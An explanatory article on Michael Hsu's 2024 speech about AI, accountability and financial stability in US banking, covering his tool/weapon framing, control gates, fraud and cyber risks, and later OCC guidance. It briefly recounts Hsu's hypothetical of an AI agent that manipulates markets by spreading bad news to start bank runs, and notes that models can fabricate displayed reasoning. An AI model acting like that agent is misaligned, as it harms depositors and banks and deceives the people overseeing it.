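# Michael Hsu's 2024 Speech on AI, Accountability and Financial Stability

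## The speech, the speaker and the occasion

*AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (2024) is a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) in banking by Michael Hsu, then Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the chief supervisor of national banks in the United States. He published it on June 6, 2024, for a conference on AI and financial stability in Washington. He discussed how AI could endanger the financial system as a whole and who should be accountable when an AI system causes harm.

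### The OCC and its acting head

Hsu's agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), is part of the US Treasury but works independently. Congress created it in 1863 to charter national banks, which means licensing them to operate. The OCC also writes rules for these banks and sends examiners to check how they manage their money and risks. In September 2025 it supervised 961 national banks and federal savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks, which together held about $16.7 trillion in assets. Congress appropriates no money for the OCC, and fees from the banks cover nearly all its costs.

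Hsu ran the OCC as acting Comptroller from May 10, 2021 to February 10, 2025. The Treasury Secretary picks the OCC's first deputy comptroller, who serves as acting Comptroller whenever no Senate-confirmed Comptroller is in office, according to American Banker's *Ex-NCUA Chair Rodney Hood tapped to lead OCC*. Janet Yellen, President Biden's Treasury Secretary, chose Hsu as first deputy while the top post was vacant, as The American Prospect reported.

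Hsu came to AI as a supervisor of very large banks rather than a technologist, having spent his career in financial regulation. According to his official OCC biography, *Michael J. Hsu*, he worked as an economist at the Treasury and at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and as a financial sector expert at the International Monetary Fund. At the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, he chaired the committee that supervised the "global systemically important" banks operating in the United States, those whose failure could bring down others. As Acting Comptroller he was also a director of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and a member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which hosted the 2024 conference.

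### What makes a risk systemic

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members are state regulators and the heads of the federal financial regulators. It watches for dangers that no single agency would catch. It mostly gathers data, coordinates the agencies and makes recommendations, but it can also place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision.

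FSOC's *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023), which was in force when Hsu spoke, defines the financial system as stable if it can withstand shocks and still support the economy by making payments, allocating resources and managing risks. A threat to stability is an event or condition that could "substantially impair" that ability, which even a large loss at one bank may not do. FSOC added the phrase "substantially impair" after commenters complained that its draft definition, read alone, would let trivial impairments count. It declined to set numerical thresholds, however, so calling something systemic remains a matter of judgment.

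FSOC names four channels through which trouble is most likely to spread:

- Exposures: creditors and investors lose money when a firm or an asset they hold fails.
- Asset liquidation: a firm in distress sells its holdings fast, and the falling prices hurt everyone who owns similar ones.
- Critical function or service: a firm stops providing something that others need and cannot readily replace.
- Contagion: people lose confidence in firms that merely resemble the one in trouble.

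The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is an example of contagion. The bank held deposits from technology companies and had put much of the money into long-term securities without managing the risk from changing interest rates. Michael Barr (2023), then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, described the events in his testimony *Bank Oversight*. On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. Depositors with balances above the insured limit saw this as a sign of distress, and talk of a run surged on social media. They withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank failed on Friday. Signature Bank then suffered a run and failed too. That Sunday the government invoked an exception for systemic risk, which let the FDIC guarantee all deposits at both banks, including those above the insured limit.

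More banks came under pressure than the two that failed. In *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used payment records to identify 22 banks whose net payments fell more than five standard deviations below normal. Five were hit on the Friday and nineteen on the Monday, including two hit on both days. These banks had less capital and less cash on average than the others, but the two groups overlapped a good deal, so weak finances explain only part of the pattern. About 82 percent of the banks that suffered runs had publicly traded shares, compared with 37 percent of the rest. The underlying working paper, *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), concludes that public signals helped depositors act together. Nearly all the banks that suffered runs survived by borrowing, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a system of government-sponsored lenders,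 and so avoided forced asset sales that could have spread the damage.

The Federal Reserve, not Hsu's agency, supervised Silicon Valley Bank. But the bank had failed only fifteen months before he spoke, and its failure provides a fair test of his claims about AI. To show a systemic risk, he needed to explain how harm at one firm would spread to many.

FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposes replacing the 2023 framework with guidance that concentrates on risky activities. FSOC (2026) was still working toward a final version at its meeting on July 15, 2026.

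### The conference of June 2024

The Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability took place on June 6 and 7, 2024, with the first day at the Treasury and the second at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had not hosted such an event in almost a decade, Sandra Lee said in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The conference grew out of FSOC's 2023 annual report, which was the first to name the growing use of AI in financial services as a vulnerability. Panels on the first day covered risks to stability, safe adoption and the views of regulators. The program for the second day included the quality of data for AI models and the intersection of the technology and finance industries. People from technology companies, finance and civil society attended along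 with agency staff, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Janet Yellen and Hsu both gave keynote addresses on the first day. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, she pointed out that financial firms had long used AI, broadly defined, to make forecasts, manage portfolios and spot fraud. The dangers she listed came largely from FSOC's framework: models too complex or opaque to understand, weak risk management, many firms relying on the same data and models, and a few vendors supplying models, data and cloud computing. She said regulators already had guidance to draw on, covering model risk management (how banks test and monitor the quantitative models they rely on) and third-party risk management (how they choose and oversee outside suppliers).

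Yellen also announced that the Treasury was launching a formal request for information that day, which is a way to gather evidence without committing the government to any action. The Treasury invited financial institutions, consumers, advocates, academics and others to comment on the uses, opportunities and risks of AI in financial services.

Her list includes a danger that Hsu did not address. If hundreds of banks rely on the same model, one flaw can cause them all to make the same mistake at once, which is perhaps the most direct way for an AI failure to become a systemic one. Hsu organized his argument around who uses AI and for what purpose. A shared flaw does not fit well into that framework, because every bank involved may be acting in good faith and with reasonable care.

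Hsu addressed the conference by livestream. The OCC (2024) announced the same day that he had also released separate written remarks to expand on his themes. The written remarks, which have 22 footnotes, are the version to rely on. They have no legal force, because a US agency ordinarily makes a binding rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comment and issuing a final version. An examiner could not fault a bank merely for ignoring them, but banks have reason to listen when their chief supervisor describes what worries him. Where Hsu described what the OCC already expected of banks, he cited existing guidance. He left much of the new work he proposed to bodies outside his control, including FSOC and the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of the government's standards agency.

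### The argument in outline

Hsu argued that AI can harm the financial system as a tool, when firms adopt it faster than they build controls for it, and as a weapon, when people use it for fraud, cyberattacks or disinformation. Both threats are worse because there is no accountability model, meaning a settled understanding of who answers for which outcome. An AI system learns much of its behavior instead of following a programmer's instructions, and a company that buys the system from outside suppliers may struggle to find out who caused a mistake or how to fix it. He proposed that banks decide in advance on control gates, points at which they stop expanding their use of AI until controls and accountability are in place. He also proposed that AI providers and their customers divide responsibility under a scheme modelled on the one in cloud computing, where the split depends on the service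 the customer buys.

Hsu uses "tool" and "weapon" to distinguish who uses AI and for what purpose, not kinds of AI. The same chatbot is a tool when a bank uses it to answer customers and a weapon when a fraudster uses it to write to them in the bank's name. The distinction is practical for a supervisor because the OCC can examine the bank but not the fraudster. The gates are also limited in what they can do about AI used as a weapon, since a criminal has no reason to stop at a gate.

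One of Hsu's own examples does not fit the definition neatly. He imagined an AI agent, a program that acts on its own toward a goal, whose owner has set it to maximize stock returns. The agent works out that it can profit by betting against banks and then spreading bad news to start runs on them. Hsu discussed this agent among the weapons, but it is a weapon only in its conduct, since its owner wanted only a good return and was using it as a tool. The example does show how a problem could spread from one firm to many, which most of his other examples do not. He conceded that his cases of unaccountable AI, an airline's chatbot and an algorithm for approving credit cards, "may seem far afield from systemic risk".

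Trust connects those smaller cases to the larger claim. Banking depends on it, as the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank showed, and Hsu thought it was probably "the limiting factor to AI adoption" more broadly. He reasoned that AI makes it easier to disclaim responsibility for a bad outcome than any other technology in recent memory. Customers have little reason to rely on a system if they cannot tell who will correct its mistakes. Hsu also said that the United States led the world in AI innovation and would have to balance technical strength with trusted use to keep that position. On this view, accountability is a condition of keeping the country's lead.

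Hsu asserted this more than he demonstrated it. He compared no countries, and the nearest thing to evidence was a 2023 survey by Plaid, a financial technology company, in which many consumers, especially younger ones, welcomed extra steps to protect their digital identity. That finding concerns security checks, not AI. His claim is also in tension with his warning about tools, because banks would hardly be in danger of adopting AI too fast if a lack of trust held adoption back. The two claims are consistent only if they apply at different times, with competition driving early adoption and trust deciding what survives the first serious failure. Hsu did not say this, but his comparison with cryptocurrency, which grew quickly and then crashed in 2022, suggests it.

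### Before and after the speech

Hsu had worked out part of this position a year earlier in *Tokenization and AI in Banking*, a speech to the American Bankers Association on June 16, 2023. He discussed AI alongside tokenization, the practice of representing assets such as shares as digital tokens. He gave banks three principles: innovate in stages, expanding only when ready; involve risk and compliance staff from the start, which he described as building the brakes along with the engine; and engage regulators early and often, asking for permission, not forgiveness. He already spoke of "guardrails and gates" and asked who, within a bank and among its vendors, was responsible for an AI system's results. But he called alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, the core challenge, whereas in 2024 he put accountability at the center and added a way of dividing it.

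Hsu left office eight months after the conference. Rodney Hood replaced him as Acting Comptroller, according to the OCC's *Rodney E. Hood Announced as Acting Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), and Jonathan Gould became Comptroller in July 2025. Hsu has continued to write about AI in finance. The editors of the trade publication Risk.net summarize one of his articles on his author page, *Mike Hsu*, as an argument that governance of AI models should focus on "actionable outcomes rather than interpretability". That is a change of emphasis from 2024, when he asked whether the benefits of wider credit could make up for the doubtful fairness of a model nobody can explain.

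He also has new employers and clients. In 2026 OSFF London, a conference on open-source software in finance, listed him as a policy advisor to Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and to the payments company Stripe. He was also a venture partner at Core Innovation Capital, an advisor to the open-source finance foundation FINOS and co-chair of a financial services working group at ML Commons, an AI engineering consortium, and he held fellowships at the University of Cambridge's business school and the Aspen Institute. The Anthropic role matters most for judging his later statements. In 2024, as a public official, he argued that the companies most able to affect what AI does carried too little responsibility for the results. Anthropic is one of those companies, and his proposal would increase its obligations.

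## AI as a tool: three phases and the gates between them

Hsu expected the danger of banks using AI as a tool to come more from haste than from any particular flaw in the technology. He argued that firms begin carefully but then compete for revenue and market share, and managers put off risk controls, thinking "we'll deal with it later". Risks then build up until there is a reckoning. He added that it is extremely hard to tell at the time when a helpful innovation has become dangerous, because the fear of falling behind overwhelms any objective sense of when to slow down. He therefore wanted banks to set their control gates in advance.

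If a bank could recognize the danger point when it arrived, it could stop there, and gates would be a needless delay. But a bank might not keep to a gate it had set for itself if competition is as strong as Hsu thought. He cited derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis and cryptocurrency before its 2022 crash as precedents.

### Derivatives and crypto as precedents

For derivatives, Hsu cited *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress. A credit derivative is a private contract that passes on the risk that a borrower will default. The two parties should confirm its terms in writing soon after they trade, to catch mistakes. Dealers often did this by fax, and the paperwork fell behind as the average number of weekly trades at large firms rose from 644 in 2004 to 1,450 in 2005. By the end of September 2005, the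 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they made in a month, and 63 percent of these were over 30 days old.

Hedge funds made the backlog worse by transferring their side of a trade to another firm without asking the dealer. The contracts required the dealer's consent, but dealers accepted the transfers afterwards, partly because of competition. A dealer might not learn who it was trading with until a payment came from an unexpected firm, which could take 90 days or more.

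This episode fits Hsu's claim about competition well, but not his claim that people cannot recognize the danger in the moment. US bank regulators knew of backlogs as early as late 2003, and a British official called the situation "an accident waiting to happen". The dealers knew too, but no dealer could stop the transfers alone, because a hedge fund it refused could go to another. In September 2005, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the 14 dealers and their regulators together. The dealers agreed on common rules and targets, and by October 2006 they had cut the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days by 94 percent, to about 5,500.

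This is a problem for the gates, which Hsu described each bank setting up for itself. A bank that stops while its rivals carry on is like a dealer that turns hedge funds away. Some restraint is possible, since two dealers did cut back business with clients that had many unconfirmed trades. But the industry as a whole never paused. It automated the confirmations and kept growing, and trading soon outpaced processing again. According to *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen*, a Risk.net article, an industry survey found that the average backlog rose from 5.5 days' worth of business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007, after a huge increase in trading.

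The backlog is also weak evidence of a systemic risk. GAO found that it had not caused wider market trouble, and only two of the dealers it interviewed reported a resulting loss of $1 million or more, which they called immaterial. This was partly luck, because few borrowers defaulted in those years. But the large losses of 2008 came from bad mortgage debt, not unsigned confirmations. Hsu explained that crisis better in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a British research center. He wrote that investors and regulators had treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from corporate bonds to complicated bundles of mortgage debt.

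On crypto, Hsu pointed to the exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said the firm had not seen risk as a "core business driver". He also cited TerraUSD, a digital coin that relied on an algorithm to keep its value steady. Its designers believed this made it less risky than other coins, but it collapsed in something like a bank run. TerraUSD is Hsu's best evidence that people can miss a danger while it builds. FTX is poor evidence for gates because a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a founder who misuses customers' money is unlikely to follow safeguards he sets for himself.

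Both precedents are innovations that ended badly, so they cannot show how often fast adoption ends badly. Hsu gave a contrary example in the 2025 essay, writing that, with hindsight, banks had run a greater risk by moving to digital systems too slowly than by moving too fast.

### Input, co-pilot and agent

Hsu decided where to put the gates by looking at the history of electronic trading, which he divided into three phases:

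- Input: computers give traders prices, valuations and forecasts, and the traders decide what to do.
- Co-pilot: computers guide and assist the traders, who can then act faster and use more complex strategies.
- Agent: computers buy and sell on the traders' behalf, following instructions that programmers wrote in advance.

He thought AI was following the same path and that the consequences of weak controls get much worse with each phase. One gate would come between the input and co-pilot phases, and another between the co-pilot and agent phases.

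The flash crash of May 6, 2010, which Hsu cited, shows why the last phase needs different controls. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission later found that one fund had used a program to sell a large block of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. As other algorithms passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. A trader can stop to ask about a strange price, but a program may trade many times before anyone looks, so the limits on it have to work as fast as it does. In 2010, prices steadied after an automatic five-second halt in futures trading.

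Hsu said a bank should have proper controls and have clearly established who is accountable before a gate opens. He did not give a more detailed test. He called the phases conceptual and accepted that banks would weigh other factors, such as whether customers deal directly with the system or a critical service depends on it. He cited the OCC's 2017 guidance on new products to support planned pauses, and its 2011 guidance on model risk management to support matching controls to a bank's risks and its use of models.

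Those other factors deserve more weight than he gave them, because the phases measure how much authority a bank gives to AI, which is only part of the risk. An agent that books meeting rooms on its own can do little harm. A faulty credit score can affect every applicant, even if loan officers only consult it.

Not every AI system passes through the phases in order. In his 2025 essay, Hsu quoted a prompt by Nathan Smith, a high school student, that told ChatGPT to act as a portfolio strategist with full control over position sizes. Hsu noted that an agent with such instructions could log in to a brokerage site and trade without further help. A bank that buys a finished agent could reach that phase on the first day, whereas traders took decades to reach it.

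### A credit decision that nobody can explain

Hsu recounts that in 2023 a bank's chief executive told him the bank had studied using AI to reconsider credit card applicants whom its standard methods had rejected. The bank concluded that it could safely lend to a significant portion of them. But it could not easily explain the AI's decisions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give specific reasons when it turns someone down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said in a circular that September that this duty holds even when a lender relies on an opaque AI model.

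Hsu did not apply his phases to this example, but doing so exposes a problem with them. The legal difficulty can arise in the input phase, where he thought the risk was lowest. In that phase, the AI only supplies a score, which a loan officer reads along with the rest of the file. If the score tips the decision, it is one of the real reasons for a denial, and the officer cannot explain it. In the co-pilot phase, the AI might draft the decision and the letter of reasons for the officer to approve. The letter would look complete, but its reasons might not be the ones that produced the decision. In the agent phase, the AI would send the letter itself. It could reach many more applicants, but the legal difficulty would be the same one that arose before the first gate.

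One way around this is to let the AI approve applicants but never reject them. The bank would give rejected applicants the reasons produced by its standard methods. This might not satisfy the law, because an applicant whom both systems turned down could argue that the AI's refusal was also a reason. The AI might also approve one group of applicants more often than another, on grounds that nobody can check. But keeping the gate shut also does harm, because some people who would repay a loan do not get one.

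Hsu later proposed a less demanding standard for explaining AI. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, he compared a conventional model to a mechanical watch. When it fails, staff can open it, find the broken part and replace it, which is why banks care about understanding their models. Nobody can yet repair generative AI this way. He argued that regulators should instead ask whether a bank can work out why a system failed and fix it.

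One of his methods breaks a task into a fixed series of small prompts, each with an output that staff can check. He wrote ten prompts for a money-laundering investigation. The AI summarizes the transaction, marks each warning sign true or false, proposes both innocent and criminal explanations, and eventually recommends whether to report the customer. If the result is wrong, staff find the prompt that caused the error and rewrite it. He acknowledged that such chains can fail at scale and that attackers can insert their own instructions. Another method, reading a model's displayed reasoning, can mislead because models sometimes make up a plausible account to fit an answer.

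This serves the bank better than the rejected applicant. The bank mainly wants its next decision to be correct, but the applicant has a legal right to the reasons for the rejection, which the bank might still be unable to give even if it repaired its system perfectly.

### Banks in lockstep

The gates apply to one bank at a time, so they do not address the risk Yellen raised at the conference, that many firms will rely on the same data and models. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, described the likely result there: "everyone is going to be acting in lockstep". Brookings' summary of the event, *AI and financial stability*, includes her comparison of this to the herd behavior that preceded the 2008 crisis. Banks that buy the same popular credit model could each test it carefully, name an executive to answer for it and pass their own gates, yet all make the same bad loans.

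Hsu's own example, the flash crash, illustrates this danger because it involved many programs reacting to one another, but he drew only the lesson about autonomy from it. Gates could even make banks more alike if the easiest way to pass one were to buy the model that rivals had already tested.

The derivatives backlog suggests that part of the remedy is for supervisors to know which AI models banks have in common. No regulator oversaw all the derivatives dealers, and none knew the size of the total backlog until the dealers began to pool their data under the 2005 agreement. (As late as 2009, GAO told Congress that no single regulator had authority over everyone in the market for credit default swaps, the main credit derivative.) Yellen suggested scenario analysis, in which regulators and firms think through possible failures in advance. Allen went further and said that in some places the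 stakes may be so high that regulators need rules to "just say no". Hsu's gates leave little room for such rules, since he presented them as pauses on the way to the next phase.

### Hsu's second thoughts

By September 2025 Hsu thought that waiting might be the greater danger. In his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, he returned to derivatives and crypto and wrote that their bad outcomes had reinforced an instinct that the status quo is always prudent. He argued that waiting becomes imprudent at some point, and that with AI "that point may be now". In an April 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026), the host asked whether banking had already reached that point, and Hsu said yes. He also said that banks can neither stand still nor sprint, and that their staff have to learn by using the tools.

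Hsu's advisory role at Anthropic is a reason for some caution here, but the OCC moved in the same direction without him. In December 2025 it warned that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to Reg Report's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The OCC also noted that some banks were using sophisticated models to improve credit underwriting.

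In the podcast, Hsu also questioned gatekeeping itself. Model risk management is a gatekeeping function, he said, because a bank cannot deploy a model until it passes review. This works well for most models, which are single-purpose calculators. But users can ask generative AI and agents for almost anything, so no test beforehand can cover everything they might do.

He had also lost faith in having a person approve each step. Someone working with a coding agent has to click "yes" every few seconds and soon stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Hsu thought these approvals gave only the appearance of oversight. This undermines the middle phase of his 2024 scheme, the co-pilot, which differs from an agent because a person still decides. If that person approves everything unread, the bank is in effect using an agent without knowing it.

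Instead of step-by-step approval, Hsu recommended "trust engineering", which means building the controls into the agent. He said a handbrake can stop a horse and buggy, but a bigger one will not stop an engine. Staff would decide what information the agent can see and which tools it can use and when, and would record its steps so they could trace mistakes. Other AI systems would check its work around the clock. Hsu described a company where AI both writes and reviews all the code. A software expert who visited it thought the checks could be stronger than human ones. Hsu warned that this approach is expensive. It may also repeat the lockstep problem inside a single bank, because an agent and a checker built on the same model can share a blind spot.

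Part of the 2024 proposal survives these criticisms. A bank can still decide in advance what an agent must do reliably before it may move money or write to customers, and who will be accountable for the agent. The bank would then widen the agent's authority one permission at a time, and test it again whenever the supplier changed the model. The idea of two gates that a technology passes through once, with human approval as the safeguard between them, is much harder to defend.

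Hsu also suggested a way to deal with competition, which the original gates did not address. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly brought down the financial system in 1998, the industry wrote detailed standards for managing the risk of trading with such firms, and regulators in effect adopted them. He urged banks to do the same for AI before a failure leads regulators to impose cruder rules. With common standards, a careful bank would not have to fear that its rivals will keep going when it stops.

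### US supervision in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the model risk guidance that Hsu relied on in 2024. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It contains no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the OCC will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. Hsu thought the exclusion made sense for open-ended systems but said it left banks asking what does apply. An opinion article in American Banker objected more sharply, arguing that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit but that not replacing it was the risk.

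The OCC gave a partial answer on November 4, 2026, when it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the OCC's official term for artificial intelligence and does not imply superhuman abilities. Under the framework, a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much authority the bank hands to the system) and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC 2026).

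Hsu's three phases correspond roughly to the transfer of agency. The OCC also considers consequences, which fills the gap that the credit card example exposed. A score that decides who gets credit could count as high risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists other factors a bank could weigh, including whether it can reverse or explain a decision. The OCC also says that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, so a bank must still give reasons for denying credit.

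According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests in the framework that banks may support their governance with "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates". Banks may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, so these gates are tied more to a system's life cycle than to its growing autonomy. The OCC also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in. The second is closer to what Hsu came to favor. These similarities are not evidence that he influenced the framework, because gates are common in project management and Hsu himself had cited the OCC's 2017 guidance in support of his own gates.

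None of this requires a bank to have gates. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the OCC wrote the framework as a resource for examiners, and that it sets no expectations for banks, which need not use it to assess themselves. A bank that gave an agent authority over payments without any gate would not breach the framework, but its examiners could still question whether it was controlling the resulting risks, because the OCC expects banks to manage those risks like any others.

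## AI as a weapon: fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation

Hsu said that AI as a weapon called for different responses from AI as a tool, because a bank can pause its own use of AI but not a criminal's. He described three threats: fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. All three predate AI, but he argued, plausibly, that AI makes them cheaper, faster and more convincing. Even so, they could grow a great deal without harming anyone beyond the firms and customers they hit.

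### Fraud and distrust

Hsu called AI-enabled fraud "a top concern". He said people could now imitate a voice cheaply and well enough to fool family, friends and even the biometric systems that identify customers by voice. He cited a Wall Street Journal reporter who cloned herself with AI and fooled her own bank. He also cited a Hong Kong case, reported in February 2024, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) of the company's chief financial officer. He expected this kind of fraud to grow as criminals got better tools, such as FraudGPT, a chatbot launched on the dark web.

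Hsu conceded that the financial impact of such incidents had generally been manageable so far. Official figures suggest that this was still true in 2025. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints that year, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 had some link to AI, and they accounted for about 4 percent of reported losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
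|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $0 | $32.3 million | 0% |
| All types | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

These numbers are too low, because many victims do not realize that a scammer used AI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for the year, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group also estimates that scams as a whole cost about seven times what victims report, so it seems to have applied the same multiplier to AI-enabled fraud instead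 of estimating it separately.

One way around the undercounting is to look at whole categories of fraud, whether or not anyone noticed the use of AI. The Hong Kong case was a business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. Reported losses from this type of fraud rose only 3 percent between 2023 and 2025, while losses from all online crime rose by about two thirds. Voice cloning of relatives in distress, another fraud that worried Hsu, cost victims a little over $5 million in 2025. Losses from investment scams, by contrast, rose 89 percent in two years. The FBI notes that these scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, each of which looks different to the victim. AI may be doing more harm by helping ordinary scams reach more people than by making spectacular deepfakes.

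None of this comes close to threatening the banking system directly. Even $6.3 billion is less than 0.04 percent of the assets of the banks the OCC supervises, and customers bear much of the loss, depending on the reimbursement rules.

Hsu thought the more important harm was distrust. If people cannot tell whether a call or a payment request is genuine, they may lose confidence in payments and banking, including at banks that have done nothing wrong. He said this was already happening in some ways, and cited the Plaid survey, in which consumers welcomed extra security steps, or "frictions". The survey is weak evidence for this, because Plaid sells identity checks and customers who welcome an extra step may trust their bank more for asking. People may also approve of security in a survey and then resent it when they are in a hurry to pay.

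Bank customers' behavior shows little sign of distrust so far. Reported losses from online crime rose 26 percent in 2025, yet total bank deposits kept growing, according to the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026). But people may keep using banks they distrust because it is hard to live without an account.

Friction has a practical benefit because slower payments leave more time to freeze stolen money. The FBI has a team that asks banks to do this before the thieves can move the money on. In 2025 it took on 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. In one case, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 to someone impersonating their lawyers, and the full amount was still in the receiving account when the FBI stepped in. Banks and technology firms have also shown interest in better identity checks. At a May 2026 roundtable, participants suggested working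 with the government on ways to authenticate people to combat AI-enabled fraud, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026).

### Cyberattacks

Hsu said criminals were using AI to write code quickly. He predicted that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, would become larger and more frequent, and that foreign governments would try more often to disrupt critical infrastructure. He warned that the "cascading risks" could be hard to foresee, but did not explain how a cascade would happen.

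A cyberattack could harm many banks at once in at least two ways. Attackers might shut down a payment processor that many banks use and could not quickly replace. They might also exploit a flaw in software that nearly every bank uses, attacking many banks before anyone repairs it. In either case, frightened people might then withdraw money from banks that nobody had attacked.

Ransomware has become more common, as Hsu expected, but the link to AI is hard to see in the FBI's data. Complaints rose from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, and victims mentioned AI in only 16 of the 2025 complaints. Victims can rarely tell how an attacker wrote the code, so that count is a poor measure of how often attackers used AI. The FBI's $32 million loss figure is also far too low, because it leaves out most of the cost of lost business and repairs. The ten most reported kinds of ransomware mainly hit manufacturing,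 healthcare and government, not finance.

Stronger evidence of a systemic danger came in April 2026. Anthropic, the AI company Hsu now advises, had developed a model called Mythos that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to an urgent meeting about it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators class all of the banks as systemically important.

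The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, but some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the meeting as a sign that the concern was systemic risk, not the dispute. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. The Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders that week, and the Bank of England planned a similar discussion.

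None of the flaws Anthropic described was specific to a financial institution, though one browser flaw could have exposed a customer's data on a bank's website. But an attacker does not need to study each bank if they all depend on the same few software products. The officials were responding to what the model could do, not to an attack, but they treated it as a shared problem for the largest banks. The episode supports Hsu's warning better than anything he cited in 2024.

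Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to a small, vetted set of companies for defensive purposes, as Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* explains. The companies included Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan, and the aim was to secure the most important systems before similar models became available. In effect, Anthropic set up a control gate. Hsu had placed gates only inside the firms that use AI, where they do not restrain attackers, but a developer can keep a dangerous model from attackers for a while.

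It cannot do so for long if other developers catch up, so the benefit depends on how well defenders use the time. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that models like Mythos also create significant opportunities to strengthen defenses and write more secure software. A fix to a common operating system protects small banks as well as large ones if they install it promptly. Small banks may struggle more to get the tools themselves, and participants at the Treasury's May roundtable named AI access for smaller institutions as a subject for joint work.

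In its spring 2026 report, the OCC wrote that AI was "significantly transforming the cyber threat landscape" by making attacks easier to launch and increasing their speed, scale and sophistication. It added that AI also helps banks defend themselves, and that prompt software updates and multifactor authentication (asking for more than one proof of identity) reduce the risk. In the fall report, released on November 12, the OCC warned that hostile actors' use of advanced AI heightens concerns about cybersecurity and fraud, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026).

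Both reports also describe a healthy banking industry. Capital and liquidity were high by historical standards in the spring, and in the first half of 2026 bank profitability reached levels not seen in more than two decades. This financial strength protects banks well against fraud losses but only partly against a cyberattack, because capital can absorb the losses from an attack but cannot restart a payment system. Regulators already require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks, though these are harder to measure than the risk of bad loans.

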